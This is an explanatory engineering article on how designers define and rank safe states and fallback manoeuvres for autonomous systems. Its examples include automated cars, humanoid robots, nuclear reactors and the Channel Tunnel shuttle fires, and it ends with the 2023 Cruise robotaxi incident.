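# Defining safe states for autonomous systems: why a safe action in one context can be unsafe in another

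## What a safe state is, and why stopping is not always one

A safe state is a condition in which a system poses no unacceptable risk after a fault or after going outside its limits. Engineers choose one in advance for any machine or program that may have to abandon its task with nobody available to take over, such as an automated car, a drone, a factory robot or a program that trades shares. Stopping is usually the first candidate, but whether it is safe depends on the machine and where it is.

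A robot vacuum cleaner that loses track of its position can switch off its motors. It stops within centimetres, and no part of it has to keep working for it to stay harmless. A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway is in the path of traffic that may be approaching at more than 100 km/h. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine what happens to automated cars after they stop. They note that stopping in a motorway lane does not usually count as safe, and that it is less critical on urban and rural roads, where the difference in speed is smaller.

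Switching off a walking humanoid robot makes it fall, possibly onto someone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, 2026) describes the robot's safe state as a standstill in which motors and software actively keep it balanced. Stopping too abruptly can push the robot past the point where its balance controller can recover, and if the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down first. During a fast run or a jump, according to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), forcing the robot to stay upright can be worse than letting it fall in a controlled way.

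Machinery standards were developed around equipment like the vacuum cleaner, which becomes harmless when its power is removed. Ding and colleagues use the term "fail-passive gap" for the mismatch between these standards and machines that cutting the power does not make safe. ISO, the international standards body, has begun to address this gap by releasing for consultation a committee draft on industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced.

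### Fail-safe, fail-degraded, fail-operational

In the car industry, the formal definition comes from ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It defines a safe state as an operating mode of an item, in case of a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk" (quoted in *Safe state*, 2025, an entry in the EU-funded glossary CCAM Taxonomy). The "item" is whatever vehicle system the engineers are analysing. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means physical injury to people. Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that a risk counts as unreasonable when society judges it "unacceptable in a certain context". The standard therefore makes safety depend on circumstances, although its definition of a safe state does not mention them. Koopman and Widen also note that this definition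 of harm is narrow. UL 4600, a later standard for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment as losses. Spacecraft and trading programs need a similarly broad definition, because their faults rarely injure anyone.

In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) shortened the definition to a state in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". Dropping the phrase about failure lets the definition cover a fault-free car as well as a faulty one. Their larger aim was to clarify related terms that engineers were using in conflicting ways. Some authors used "fail-operational" for a system that keeps working at full performance after a fault, others for one that keeps just enough function to reach a stop. The taxonomy separates the cases with four questions: whether a fault is present, whether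 the system is still in a safe state, whether it still does its job, and whether it does so as well as a fault-free system should.

| Term | Fault present? | Safe state kept? | Still does its job? | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | No | Yes | Yes | Nominal or better |
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nominal or better |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Below nominal |
| Fail-safe | Yes | Yes | No | None required |
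| Fail-unsafe | Yes | No | Either | Irrelevant |

A fail-safe system stops performing its function and moves to a well-defined condition in which it poses no unreasonable risk. An automated car that loses part of its vision and continues more slowly is fail-degraded, provided the slower driving is safe. If the car instead parks in an acceptable place, it is fail-safe.

Which of these labels applies depends on whether we are describing a component or the whole system, as the taxonomy's example of electronic steering shows. Two motors, A and B, turn the front wheels. Motor A develops a fault and stops exerting any force on the steering. Taken by itself, motor A is fail-safe because it has stopped working and settled in a defined condition. The label for the steering as a whole depends on motor B. If B alone can supply the full intended steering force, the steering is fail-operational. If B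 can supply less than that but still enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If the design had no motor B, the same fault in A would leave a moving car that nobody could steer.

A label such as "fail-safe" does not hold for every fault either. Stolte and colleagues attach it to a particular combination of faults, and a single combination that the designers failed to cover is enough to invalidate a claim about the whole system. Since *n* distinct faults can combine in 2ⁿ − 1 ways, there are more than a million combinations for twenty faults. Car engineers commonly assume one fault at a time to keep the problem manageable. Someone judging a claim that a system is fail-safe should therefore ask for the list of faults it covers. Stolte and colleagues also concede that faults in a complex system may not be separate, countable units.

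### Trigger, fallback, target state and way out

A fallback is the sequence of actions that takes a system from normal operation to its safe state. A designer has to specify this sequence, the trigger that starts it, the target state in which it ends, and the conditions under which the system may leave that state. An instruction such as "stop if something goes wrong" leaves most of this unspecified.

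Ding and colleagues specified all four for a humanoid that carries small cubes between two stations in a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres. The trigger occurs when a person or the robot breaks a light curtain on the open side of the cell, or when someone presses the emergency stop. Loss of the radio link also halts the robot. The fallback is a controlled halt with the motors still powered, and the target state is standing still, in balance. Before the robot can move again, an operator must clear the intrusion or release the emergency stop, then acknowledge the event on a control panel.

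The engineers broke communication with the robot in four different ways, three times each, and it reached a stable stand every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. These results are encouraging, but a stop that failed one time in five would still succeed twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. By comparison, a conventional Siemens emergency stop cuts power through two monitored switches, and that switching stage has a calculated dangerous failure rate of about 1.5 in a billion per hour. No such figure exists for the humanoid's balancing software, which has to keep working after the stop because the robot remains in the target state only while it keeps its balance.

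Two components usually carry out the plan. A runtime monitor checks the system as it operates and decides when the fallback must start. A backup controller, simpler than the main one and easier to trust, then takes over and brings the system to its safe state. Stolte and colleagues describe such an arrangement for an automated car, called Safe Halt. While the main driving software is working properly, it supplies an emergency path to a stopping place, with a maximum speed for each point along the path. If the main software can no longer keep the car safe, a selector hands control to Safe Halt, which follows that path and adjusts the car's speed to avoid obstacles that a separate detection system reports. Because the main software chooses the stopping place before it fails, the backup has a much smaller problem to solve. A monitor can also be predictive. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors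 for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that estimates whether a humanoid could still stop safely from its present posture.

How a vehicle leaves its stopped state gets the least attention. Kröger and Brettin found that European rules let a fully automated vehicle leave that state once a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause of the stop is gone. They found no instructions for a vehicle that must get off the road while its fault persists.

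### When the least risky option is still too risky

In automated driving, the target state is called a minimal risk condition. The engineering society SAE's widely used definition is a "stable, stopped condition" to which a driver or the automation brings a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The driving that brings the vehicle to this state is called a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it can range from braking in lane to pulling onto the hard shoulder.

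A minimal risk condition may not be a safe state. ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction, equates the two, but the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes them. Stolte and colleagues argue convincingly for the distinction, because a minimal risk condition only has to carry less risk than the alternatives, while a safe state has to keep risk below a set threshold. If a car loses power in a tunnel with no hard shoulder, stopping in its lane may be the best it can do. That is then its minimal risk condition, even though the risk can still be higher than anyone would accept.

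Stopping can also be unsafe on slower roads. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The researchers varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following vehicle reacted, and concluded that straight-line braking was an unsafe fallback under their assumptions. This is compatible with Kröger and Brettin's remark that urban stops are less critical, because they were comparing the risk of standing still on two kinds of road, while the simulation concerned the braking beforehand.

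This distinction matters for certification, because a test can confirm that a car always reaches its minimal risk condition without showing that the condition is acceptable. Stolte and colleagues classify the Safe Halt example as fail-safe only because they presume that the stopping place is a safe state, and they say that proving it would take further research. Regulators' wording may be starting to reflect the distinction too. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under these rules, manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposed amendment to the draft that would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a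 mitigated risk condition", which implies only that the risk has been reduced.

### A safe state belongs to a system in a context

Stopping can be harmless in one situation and deadly in another, so a list of a machine's safe states has to specify the context in which each one is safe: the fault, the abilities the machine has left, its surroundings, the phase of its task and the time until help arrives.

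A little notation makes the dependence explicit. For a given system, let *c* stand for the context and *s* for a state that the system can still reach in it. Let *r*(*s*, *c*) be the risk of going to *s* and remaining there, and let *τ* be the highest risk that counts as acceptable. The acceptable states are then

*S*(*c*) = { *s* reachable in *c* : *r*(*s*, *c*) ≤ *τ* }.

When the humanoid is standing on both feet, *S*(*c*) contains the balanced standstill. When it is running fast, *S*(*c*) may not contain that state, because trying to reach it is too dangerous. *S*(*c*) can also be empty. Some reachable state still has the lowest risk, but it is not a safe state. Restricting minimal risk conditions to stopped vehicles complicates this, because a car may have no acceptable place to stop but still have an acceptable way to drive on slowly.

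A small change in context can make a safe state unreachable. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) argues that, for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, designers must fix the boundary, in distance and speed, beyond which the car can only mitigate harm. As an illustration, a car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop. If it starts braking 20 metres before the crossing, it can stop before reaching it. If it starts at 10 metres, it reaches the crossing still moving at about 26 km/h.

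Under ISO 26262, society judges risk "in a certain context", which could mean that the threshold *τ* for tolerable risk is higher in some circumstances than in others. That is reasonable up to a point, but if *τ* rises whenever nothing better is available, every minimal risk condition becomes safe by definition and the test can no longer identify unsafe ones.

Other people and machines are the part of the context that a vehicle's own sensors capture worst. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis in San Francisco that immobilised themselves to avoid a crash and so got in the way of emergency crews. The fire department counted 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, including incidents of other kinds. Nobody showed definitively that any of them had injured a person, so the evidence is of added risk through delay and distraction. Robotaxis were also stranded in large groups, and observers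 attributed one such stranding to a concert that overloaded the mobile network. A kerbside stop that is acceptable for one car may not be acceptable when a whole fleet stops at once. Kröger and Brettin also warn that even a hard shoulder may not stay safe as traffic changes after the stop.

All this affects where a system should operate. Its operational design domain is the range of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which its designers intend it to work. People usually base that range on what the system can do when it is working properly. For cars with remote drivers, Brettin and colleagues propose basing it on the fallback, so that the car may go only where it could still reach an adequate minimal risk condition if the connection dropped. In the notation above, *S*(*c*) must not be empty for any context in the domain, including those that a foreseeable fault creates. Koopman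 and Widen would add the contexts just outside the domain, since sudden events can force a vehicle out of it and the vehicle then still needs an acceptably safe response. Kröger and Brettin similarly conclude that automated cars in general should perhaps stay off a stretch of road they can drive well if a breakdown there would leave them nowhere acceptable to stop.

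## Comparing candidate safe states for a given context

Designers can check that a system always has somewhere acceptable to go only by comparing the states open to it in each context. They have to do most of this before the system enters service, because a car that has just lost a sensor may have a second or two to act. The procedure runs in this order:

1. List the faults that could occur and the abilities that each one leaves.
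2. List the phases of the task and the surroundings in which each fault could strike.
3. For each combination of fault, phase and surroundings, name the states the system could still reach.
4. Estimate the risk of going to each state and remaining there.
5. Rank the states, and check whether the best one is good enough.
6. Record the assumptions behind the ranking, so that someone can redo it when one of them changes.

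### Describing the context and naming candidates

The first two steps describe the "context of safe operation", a term from Osborne and Hawkins's *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*. They divide it into the things and conditions the system must deal with safely, the tasks it can perform autonomously, and the scenarios that arise as it performs them. Their example is a driverless shuttle between an airport terminal and its car parks. If the shuttle's front lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, stops working, the danger depends on what the shuttle is doing, who is nearby and what the weather is like. Its cameras might be enough for it to continue slowly on an empty straight road, but they might not be enough at a pedestrian crossing in heavy rain.

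It helps to record a fault by the abilities it removes. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* describes earlier work on "capability nets", in which a broad behaviour such as driving along a road depends on narrower abilities such as perceiving the lanes and controlling sideways movement. An engineer can trace the effects of a broken camera up the net to the manoeuvres it rules out. Two faults that rule out the same manoeuvres can then be recorded as one entry.

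Even so, the list grows quickly. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly thirty reasons why an automated car might have to stop. If each could occur in five phases of a journey and ten kinds of surroundings, there would be nearly 1,500 combinations, even without considering two faults at once. Osborne and Hawkins warn against trying to catalogue everything the system might meet, down to the colour of people's clothes. They start with a coarse description and add detail only where a safety analysis shows that it matters. For a robot that carries packages around an office, their first version listed little more than rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift. The analysis then showed that sensors might miss some objects, so the team tested a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container under different lighting. No single sensor detected all three in every condition. In darkness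 the robot needed both its lidar and its point-cloud sensing, so losing either one in the dark became a case to plan for.

*From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (2018) models the hazards of a partly automated car as a graph of states. It merges states that are equivalent for mitigation, which makes comparison easier, and looks for the safest state the car can still reach.

The candidates in step three should include ways of carrying on as well as ways of stopping. For the shuttle, they might be braking in its lane, pulling over to the kerb, and creeping to the next stop using only its cameras. Sometimes the best candidate is a return to normal conditions. Guidance from the University of York on assuring autonomous systems gives the example of a submersible that has sunk below its permitted depth and should rise again. A car caught in extreme weather cannot change the weather,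 so its designers need to choose a different safe state.

Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to cope with different degradations. A hierarchy is a practical way to store the result of the comparison, since the vehicle can take the best option it can still carry out. But some faults change the order itself, so a single fixed order is not always reliable.

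### Questions that separate the candidates

A few questions often eliminate some candidates before anyone estimates a probability. One is whether the state needs power or active control to persist. A nuclear reactor, for example, still needs cooling after it shuts down. Inserting the control rods stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive fragments already in the fuel keep releasing heat. This decay heat is about 6.5% of the reactor's previous power just after shutdown, 1.5% after an hour, 0.4% after a day and 0.2% after a week. A reactor that had been producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would still be producing 12 megawatts after a day. Without cooling, the core can reach unsafe temperatures within hours or days.

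At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down as intended after the earthquake. The tsunami then knocked out the power that their cooling depended on, and three cores melted. The safe state therefore had to include cooling as well as shutdown, and cooling required pumps, electricity to run them and a supply of water.

If a safe state must survive a loss of power, the designer has to choose what each part does without it. A spring can push a control valve either open or closed when its air or electricity fails. A valve that feeds fuel to a burner should normally close, while one that supplies cooling water to a vessel where a chemical reaction is giving off heat should normally open. The valves may be identical, so the designer has to understand the process to choose the right position for each. *What is Safe state*, a forum post on IEC 61511, the process industry's standard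 for automatic safety systems, notes that some processes are safe only while they keep running and that others must pass through several states to reach the final one. A plant's fallback therefore has to specify which valves open, which close, and which pumps keep running. Losing the air supply moves every valve connected to it at once, so designers need to check the resting positions together.

The comparison should also consider whether the system can reach each state with the functions it still has. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1303/2014* (2014) on railway tunnels calls for a burning train to leave the tunnel "whenever possible" or, if appropriate, to stop at a point inside equipped for evacuation and firefighting. Leaving is an option only if the train can keep moving and the passengers can be protected until it is out.

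In the Channel Tunnel, these requirements lead to opposite rules for two kinds of train, as the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Fire on HGV shuttle in the Channel Tunnel* (2007) explains. Cars and coaches travel in enclosed wagons with fire-resistant screens between them. If one catches fire, the passengers move to neighbouring wagons and the train drives out. Lorries travel in open-sided wagons that cannot contain a fire, and their drivers sit in a separate coach. A lorry shuttle with a confirmed fire therefore makes a controlled stop unless it is already approaching the exit. Everyone on board then escapes into a service tunnel, where fans maintain a higher pressure to keep smoke out.

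Until 1996, lorry shuttles that caught fire were also supposed to drive out of the Channel Tunnel. That November, the driver of a burning shuttle tried to do so, but a warning of a serious problem with the train forced a stop 19 km into the tunnel. According to official findings reported by IFSEC Global, the fire had grown from about 1.5 megawatts before the train entered to 10 megawatts when it stopped, and may then have reached 50. Richard Hope wrote in *Railway Gazette* the following spring that smoke surrounded the coach and trapped the 34 people on board for about 25 minutes, partly because the crew could not tell which escape door they had stopped beside. They all survived. *The Independent* reported that the safety authority told the operator, Eurotunnel, to abandon its drive-through policy.

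When a lorry caught fire on another shuttle in August 2006, the train stopped 20.5 km into the tunnel. All 34 people on board were in the service tunnel within ten minutes of the stop, and nobody was hurt. Controllers had slowed the trains to 100 km/h, and at that speed driving out would have taken 25 to 30 minutes from the first smoke alarm. The comparison favours stopping, although Eurotunnel had improved its training, its procedures and the coach's smoke seals between the two fires, which also differed in size.

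The driver in 1996 ended up in a state that nobody had chosen, because the fallback needed the burning train to keep running. The newer plan has a similar weakness. Eurotunnel later built special areas in the tunnel to contain fires, but *Fire on board a freight shuttle in the Channel Tunnel* reports that a burning shuttle lost its electricity supply in 2015 and stopped beyond the last of them. All 42 people on board still got out in less than 15 minutes. For each candidate, it therefore helps to ask where the system will be if the fallback fails partway through.

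Which state is safest may also depend on how long the system has to stay in it. Under the European tunnel rules, an unplanned stop of more than ten minutes counts as an incident even without a fire or a collision. The stop itself does not endanger the passengers, but they may panic and climb down into the tunnel, where they face other dangers. If a designer assumes that help will arrive in five minutes, the assessment does not cover a wait of an hour.

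Candidate safe states also differ in whether their outcomes can be undone and in whom they protect. An electromagnetic door lock, for example, holds only while current flows, so it releases in a power cut. That is right for an office stairwell, where people may have to escape from a fire. Other locks stay shut without power, which suits the outside of a medicine store. Locksmiths call the first kind "fail-safe" and the second "fail-secure", a narrower use of "fail-safe" than the engineering one. Either lock can return to its old position when the power comes back, but harm done in the meantime may be permanent, and a death behind a locked door is far worse than a theft.

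Reversibility matters most when the trigger is unreliable. If nine alarms in ten are false, little is lost when the system can leave the safe state within a minute, but an irreversible state does its damage ten times for every real fault. Flight termination, which may destroy an aircraft to protect people on the ground, needs much stronger justification than landing does.

Sometimes a better design removes the conflict. A door can stay locked from the outside while a mechanical handle always opens it from the inside, which lets people escape without letting thieves in. This does not work for a prison cell, because its lock is meant to hold the people inside. If the cell stays locked in a fire, their safety depends on how soon an officer arrives with a key.

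### Estimating expected harm

The candidates that remain often trade one risk for another. A state that is dangerous to reach may be safe to stay in, and the reverse. To compare them, designers can estimate

expected harm = harm during the fallback + (hazard rate in the state × exposure time × severity).

Harm during the fallback is the expected harm on the way to the state, found by multiplying the probability of each kind of accident by the harm it would do and adding up the results. It should include the chance that the system never reaches the state. The hazard rate is the expected number of accidents per minute once the system is in the state, and exposure time is how long it must stay there before someone recovers or repairs it. Severity is the average harm per accident in that state, in the same unit the designers use throughout. The total estimates the risk written earlier as *r*(*s*,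 *c*).

Suppose an automated car on a motorway has to stop, and help is 20 minutes away. It can brake in its lane or cross to the hard shoulder. The collision probabilities here are invented, and every collision is given a severity of 1. Braking in lane carries a 0.0001 chance of a collision, and each minute stopped there adds 0.001. Crossing to the shoulder carries a higher chance, 0.002, but each minute stopped there adds only 0.0001.

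| Candidate | During the fallback | Over 20 minutes in the state | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0201 |
| Hard shoulder, sensors working | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Hard shoulder, sensors failed | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.052 |

With working sensors, stopping in lane is about five times as dangerous as stopping on the shoulder, even though the car can reach a stop in lane far more safely. Now suppose the fault has disabled the sensors that watch the neighbouring lane, raising the risk of the lane change to 0.05. The shoulder itself is as safe as before, but the total risk of going there is now 0.052, so stopping in lane becomes the better choice. Both candidates end in a standstill, so a rule that less movement means less risk cannot properly distinguish them. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) identifies that rule as an assumption behind minimal risk conditions.

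The same figures show how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. With help 20 minutes away, the shoulder remains the better choice until the probability of a collision during the lane change reaches 0.0181, about nine times the figure for working sensors. Designers may never know the true probability, but they may be able to say with some confidence whether it is above or below 0.0181. The decision also depends on how soon help arrives. Stopping in lane is better only if help arrives within about two minutes when the sensors are working, or within 55 minutes when they have failed.

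Treating all collisions as equally severe is a strong assumption. If a collision during the lane change were typically a sideswipe, a third as harmful as a lorry hitting a stationary car, the shoulder's figure with a failed sensor would drop from 0.052 to about 0.019. The shoulder would then be slightly better than the lane again.

Multiplying the hazard rate by the exposure time also assumes that the rate stays constant. A reactor's decay heat falls after shutdown, whereas the 1996 tunnel fire grew after the train stopped. In such cases designers have to add up the risk over successive intervals, each with its own rate. The formula also leaves out the risk of leaving the safe state afterwards. Kröger and Brettin point out that an operator may leave a working car on the hard shoulder because rejoining fast traffic would be more dangerous. When the candidates differ in this exit risk, the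 comparison needs a third term for it.

The state that ranks first may still be unacceptable. According to Kröger and Brettin's summary, Gyllenhammar and colleagues would judge a minimal risk condition by the risk of the position, how often vehicles go there and how quickly someone resolves the stop. The expected harm covers only a single stop. If each of 100,000 cars stopped on the shoulder once a year, with 0.004 expected collisions per stop, the fleet would have about 400 collisions a year. A regulator might reject that even if the shoulder was the best choice every time. The remedy would then be to reduce faults, send help faster or keep the cars off that road.

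### Where such estimates fail

Good data for these sums rarely exist, because serious faults are uncommon and each leaves the system in a slightly different condition. Kröger and Brettin drew a diagram, without values, comparing the risks of staying in lane, moving to the shoulder and returning to traffic, and noted that real figures might change the order. They explored what could happen after a stop in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, which is a sensible way to find cases but cannot supply probabilities.

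Risk figures from normal operation are probably too optimistic to use for emergencies. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) counted a conflict between two vehicles as high-risk if they would have touched within one second at their current speeds and headings. That happened in 16% of lane changes after encountering a crash, compared with 6% of ordinary lane changes that the route required and 4% of those that drivers chose to make. These were near misses, and none involved the failed sensors of the example, but they suggest that designers who rely on everyday driving data will underestimate the risk of an emergency lane change. It is safer to use a range of risk estimates and check whether the ranking of the candidate states holds across all of it. If the ranking reverses within the range, the designers need better evidence or a fallback that depends less on the uncertain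 number.

Contexts that nobody listed are harder to deal with because the analysis has no row for them. The York guidance acknowledges that engineers can analyse only the features of an unfamiliar environment that they can imagine. Its example is a drone that severe weather blows out to sea, where it loses contact with its base. If the designers had considered only flights over land, "land immediately" might have ranked first in every context they examined, but it would put this drone in the water. Osborne and Hawkins repeat their analysis whenever the design changes, which catches some omissions, although they have demonstrated the method on only one robot.

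Designers therefore also need a default for contexts the system does not recognise. According to the guidance, general principles may have to cover what a list cannot. Osborne and Hawkins suggest that a system in an unsafe condition should go wherever it presents the lowest risk of harm, such as the place where it obstructs least. This is a reasonable default, but the system has to be able to identify that place, which may not be a safe state. Brettin and colleagues similarly argue that a car's manoeuvre should not be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre" if it is carried out without assessing the surroundings, because the car would reach an acceptable place only by luck.

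People can also agree on every probability and still disagree about the ranking if they differ over whose risk counts. Stopping a burning lorry shuttle protects the people on board but leaves the fire inside the tunnel. Hope reported that the new policy increased the risk of damage to the tunnel, and that the insurance bill for the 1996 fire would probably exceed £200 million. The European tunnel rules cover risks to passengers and on-board staff, but not financial loss from damage to trains and tunnels or the danger to people living nearby if a tunnel collapsed. An insurer, a passenger and someone living above the tunnel could each assign a different severity to the same outcome.

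A single total hides such differences. Suppose one fallback puts nearly all its risk on a car's occupants, while another with a slightly lower total puts it on people working beside the road. The second ranks higher under the formula, although the road workers gain nothing from the journey and never agreed to the risk. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Skoglund and colleagues, 2020) proposes separate limits on the frequency of accidents in each class of severity, so that a reduction in minor injuries cannot offset an increase in deaths. Designers could similarly calculate separate totals for occupants, other road users and bystanders. If one candidate is best for every group, they can choose it without deciding how much weight each group deserves.

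If no candidate is best for everyone, someone has to choose, and that person is rarely among those at risk. The York guidance observes that a car's occupants and other road users bear the risk, while the engineers who build the car judge whether that risk is acceptable. It therefore calls for a written record of which risks each party is prepared to bear, and for engineers to explain why they accepted those risks.

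## Road vehicles: choosing where and how to stop

Most of the car industry's vocabulary for stopping comes from J3016, the SAE document that defines the levels of driving automation. A level 3 car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over. A level 4 car must handle its own failures within its operational design domain, and a level 5 car must do so wherever a person could drive. At both levels, the automated driving system must therefore bring the car to a minimal risk condition without a driver's help.

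J3016 does not specify where a vehicle should stop. Under its definition, the minimal risk condition varies with the failure, the operational design domain and the circumstances at the time. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium pointed out in *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) that J3016 contains no test of whether a particular stop was good enough.

In an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that this makes the definition circular. Suppose a manufacturer builds a car that can only brake in its own lane. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state the car can reach under the circumstances, this car reaches it every time and qualifies as level 4. Yet a car that only stops in its lane when the driver fails to respond has long been the standard example of level 3.

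Smith proposes splitting the term "minimal risk condition" in two. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the state the car can reach with whatever still works. The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given the condition of the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring any fault in the driving system. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane, because no driving system could do better. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors the car needs to find a clear path to the shoulder, a stop in the lane may be the best attainable condition, but the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder. The driving system has then failed, even though it did the best it could. Smith also proposes that the expected condition should at least require the car to stop outside any active lane, unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents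 it.

Under this scheme, a poor design does not lower the standard a car is held to. A car with an inadequate backup battery is still expected to reach the shoulder after a power failure, and stopping short counts against it. Smith concedes that the boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

J3016 has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for a stop that the vehicle makes when the driving system is too badly damaged to control it. The vehicle may have very little time to make this stop. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. Small rounding errors had led the software to wrongly detect a mismatch in the car's location and shut the system down, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview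 of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

### Ranking the stopping places

Smith had earlier suggested a hierarchy of places that might qualify, from an active lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a car park or even the front of a hospital emergency department. The consortium's guidance has only two categories. "Park vehicle" means leaving the driving lane and parking, and "stop-in-path" means a controlled stop in the current lane or path. The consortium prefers parking but accepts stop-in-path in listed cases, including a broken axle, a flooded road, sudden white-out snow, and traffic so slow that the car would run out of reserve power before reaching the side.

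The list also includes a large-scale conflict between sensors, where several that should agree give different readings. Smith disagrees with the consortium here and would count a stop in the lane for that reason as a failure of the driving system. Both approaches lead to the same action in the moment, but Smith's is more useful for judging the design because it keeps a record of how often the system failed.

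The consortium adds two requirements that apply wherever the car stops. The car must always be able to make a controlled stop, so at 120 km/h it needs enough reserve power to brake from that speed. Once stopped, it must stay in place without relying on power.

A later standard, ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), classifies the manoeuvres that lead to the stop. It separates stops in a traffic lane from stops on the road shoulder and allows a car to change from one type to another partway through. Part 1 sets requirements and tests for the two simplest types. In a straight stop the car brakes while staying stable, and in an in-lane stop it also steers to stay in its lane. The aim is to stop in the "safest achievable way", which may take longer than hard braking. The car may break traffic rules to do this, for instance by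 stopping where it is illegal to stop.

The standard does not cover how the car detects a failure or decides to begin the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible triggers. A car could therefore pass every test in Part 1 without leaving its lane or showing that it starts the manoeuvre when it should.

BSI, the British standards body, published a finer ranking of stopping places in 2024. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues list them from lowest risk to highest in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*: designated parking areas, lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, bus or cycle lanes, and stops that completely block a lane. The ranking is only a starting point, because weather, traffic density, the shape of the road at that spot, the number of passengers and the type of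 cargo can change the risk of a place. BSI also combines the trigger, the manoeuvre and the stopped condition into a "minimal risk event", so that designers assess them together.

A ranked list of fallbacks also helps manufacturers support their safety claims. They limit these claims to an operational design domain, and Gyllenhammar and colleagues point out that such a claim holds only if the car has a strategy for staying inside that domain throughout its operation. A car with one fixed fallback has no such strategy when a fault rules out that fallback.

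### One failed sensor on three roads

Suppose a car loses its forward lidar. Its steering, brakes, and side and rear sensors still work, as does a forward camera that its designers trust to detect obstacles up to 30 metres away. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it can stop within those 30 metres from about 43 km/h. Below that speed it can still drive with care. These figures are invented to illustrate the choice.

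A car travelling at 30 km/h on a residential street can stop in about 16 metres, and braking in its lane carries little risk in itself. But if parked cars leave room for only one vehicle to pass, the stopped car blocks ambulances and fire engines. It is better for the car to slow to 20 km/h and look for a legal space at the kerb, clear of driveways and hydrants. At that speed, it reaches a space 200 metres away in 36 seconds. If the camera also fails on the way, the car should brake where it is, which takes less than 2.5 seconds.

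On a motorway at 110 km/h, the same car needs about 170 metres to stop but can detect obstacles only 30 metres ahead. It has to slow down at once, and slowing to 43 km/h takes about six seconds and 130 metres. Staying in its lane while it slows would put it in the path of faster traffic behind, so it should use those seconds to move to the shoulder, using the side and rear sensors to check for a gap. It must also check that the shoulder is clear ahead, and the lidar's last complete scan can help if it reached far enough. A path computed after the failure would be based on less information, which is a good reason to prepare an emergency path continuously, as the Safe Halt design does. If the side sensors have failed too, changing lanes may be more dangerous than staying in the lane, as the earlier comparison of lane and shoulder showed.

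If the car is in a tunnel with no shoulder and a kilometre still to go, it is very likely better to continue slowly, with hazard lights flashing, and stop at the first safe place outside. At 43 km/h, the car would be out in less than a minute and a half. If it stopped in the lane, it might wait 20 minutes for help while other vehicles approached it at 80 km/h. The consortium's guidance allows a car to continue at lower speed when backup sensing makes that possible.

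The car should stop instead if there is smoke ahead, because it might be driving towards a fire. It might also have to stop if the camera cannot cope with the glare at the tunnel mouth. If the camera fails in the tunnel, the car can only stop in its lane and alert the tunnel's operator, who may be able to close the tunnel to traffic. That stop fails Smith's test, because a healthy driving system in the same vehicle would have driven out. If the designers found that one foreseeable fault could disable both sensors, they would have to add a third or keep the car out of such tunnels.

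### When pulling over was the wrong response

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car stopped, but its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then began to pull over out of traffic. It dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (about 6 metres), according to the California State Assembly. Investigators hired by Cruise found that it reached between 7 and 8 mph (about 12 km/h).

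Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible because it clears the lane, protects the occupants from a second collision, and moves the car to a better stopping place under every ranking described above. But this is safe only if the space around and beneath the car is clear. Here a person was under the car, so the only acceptable state was to stay where it was, and the car caused further injury by trying to reach a better place.

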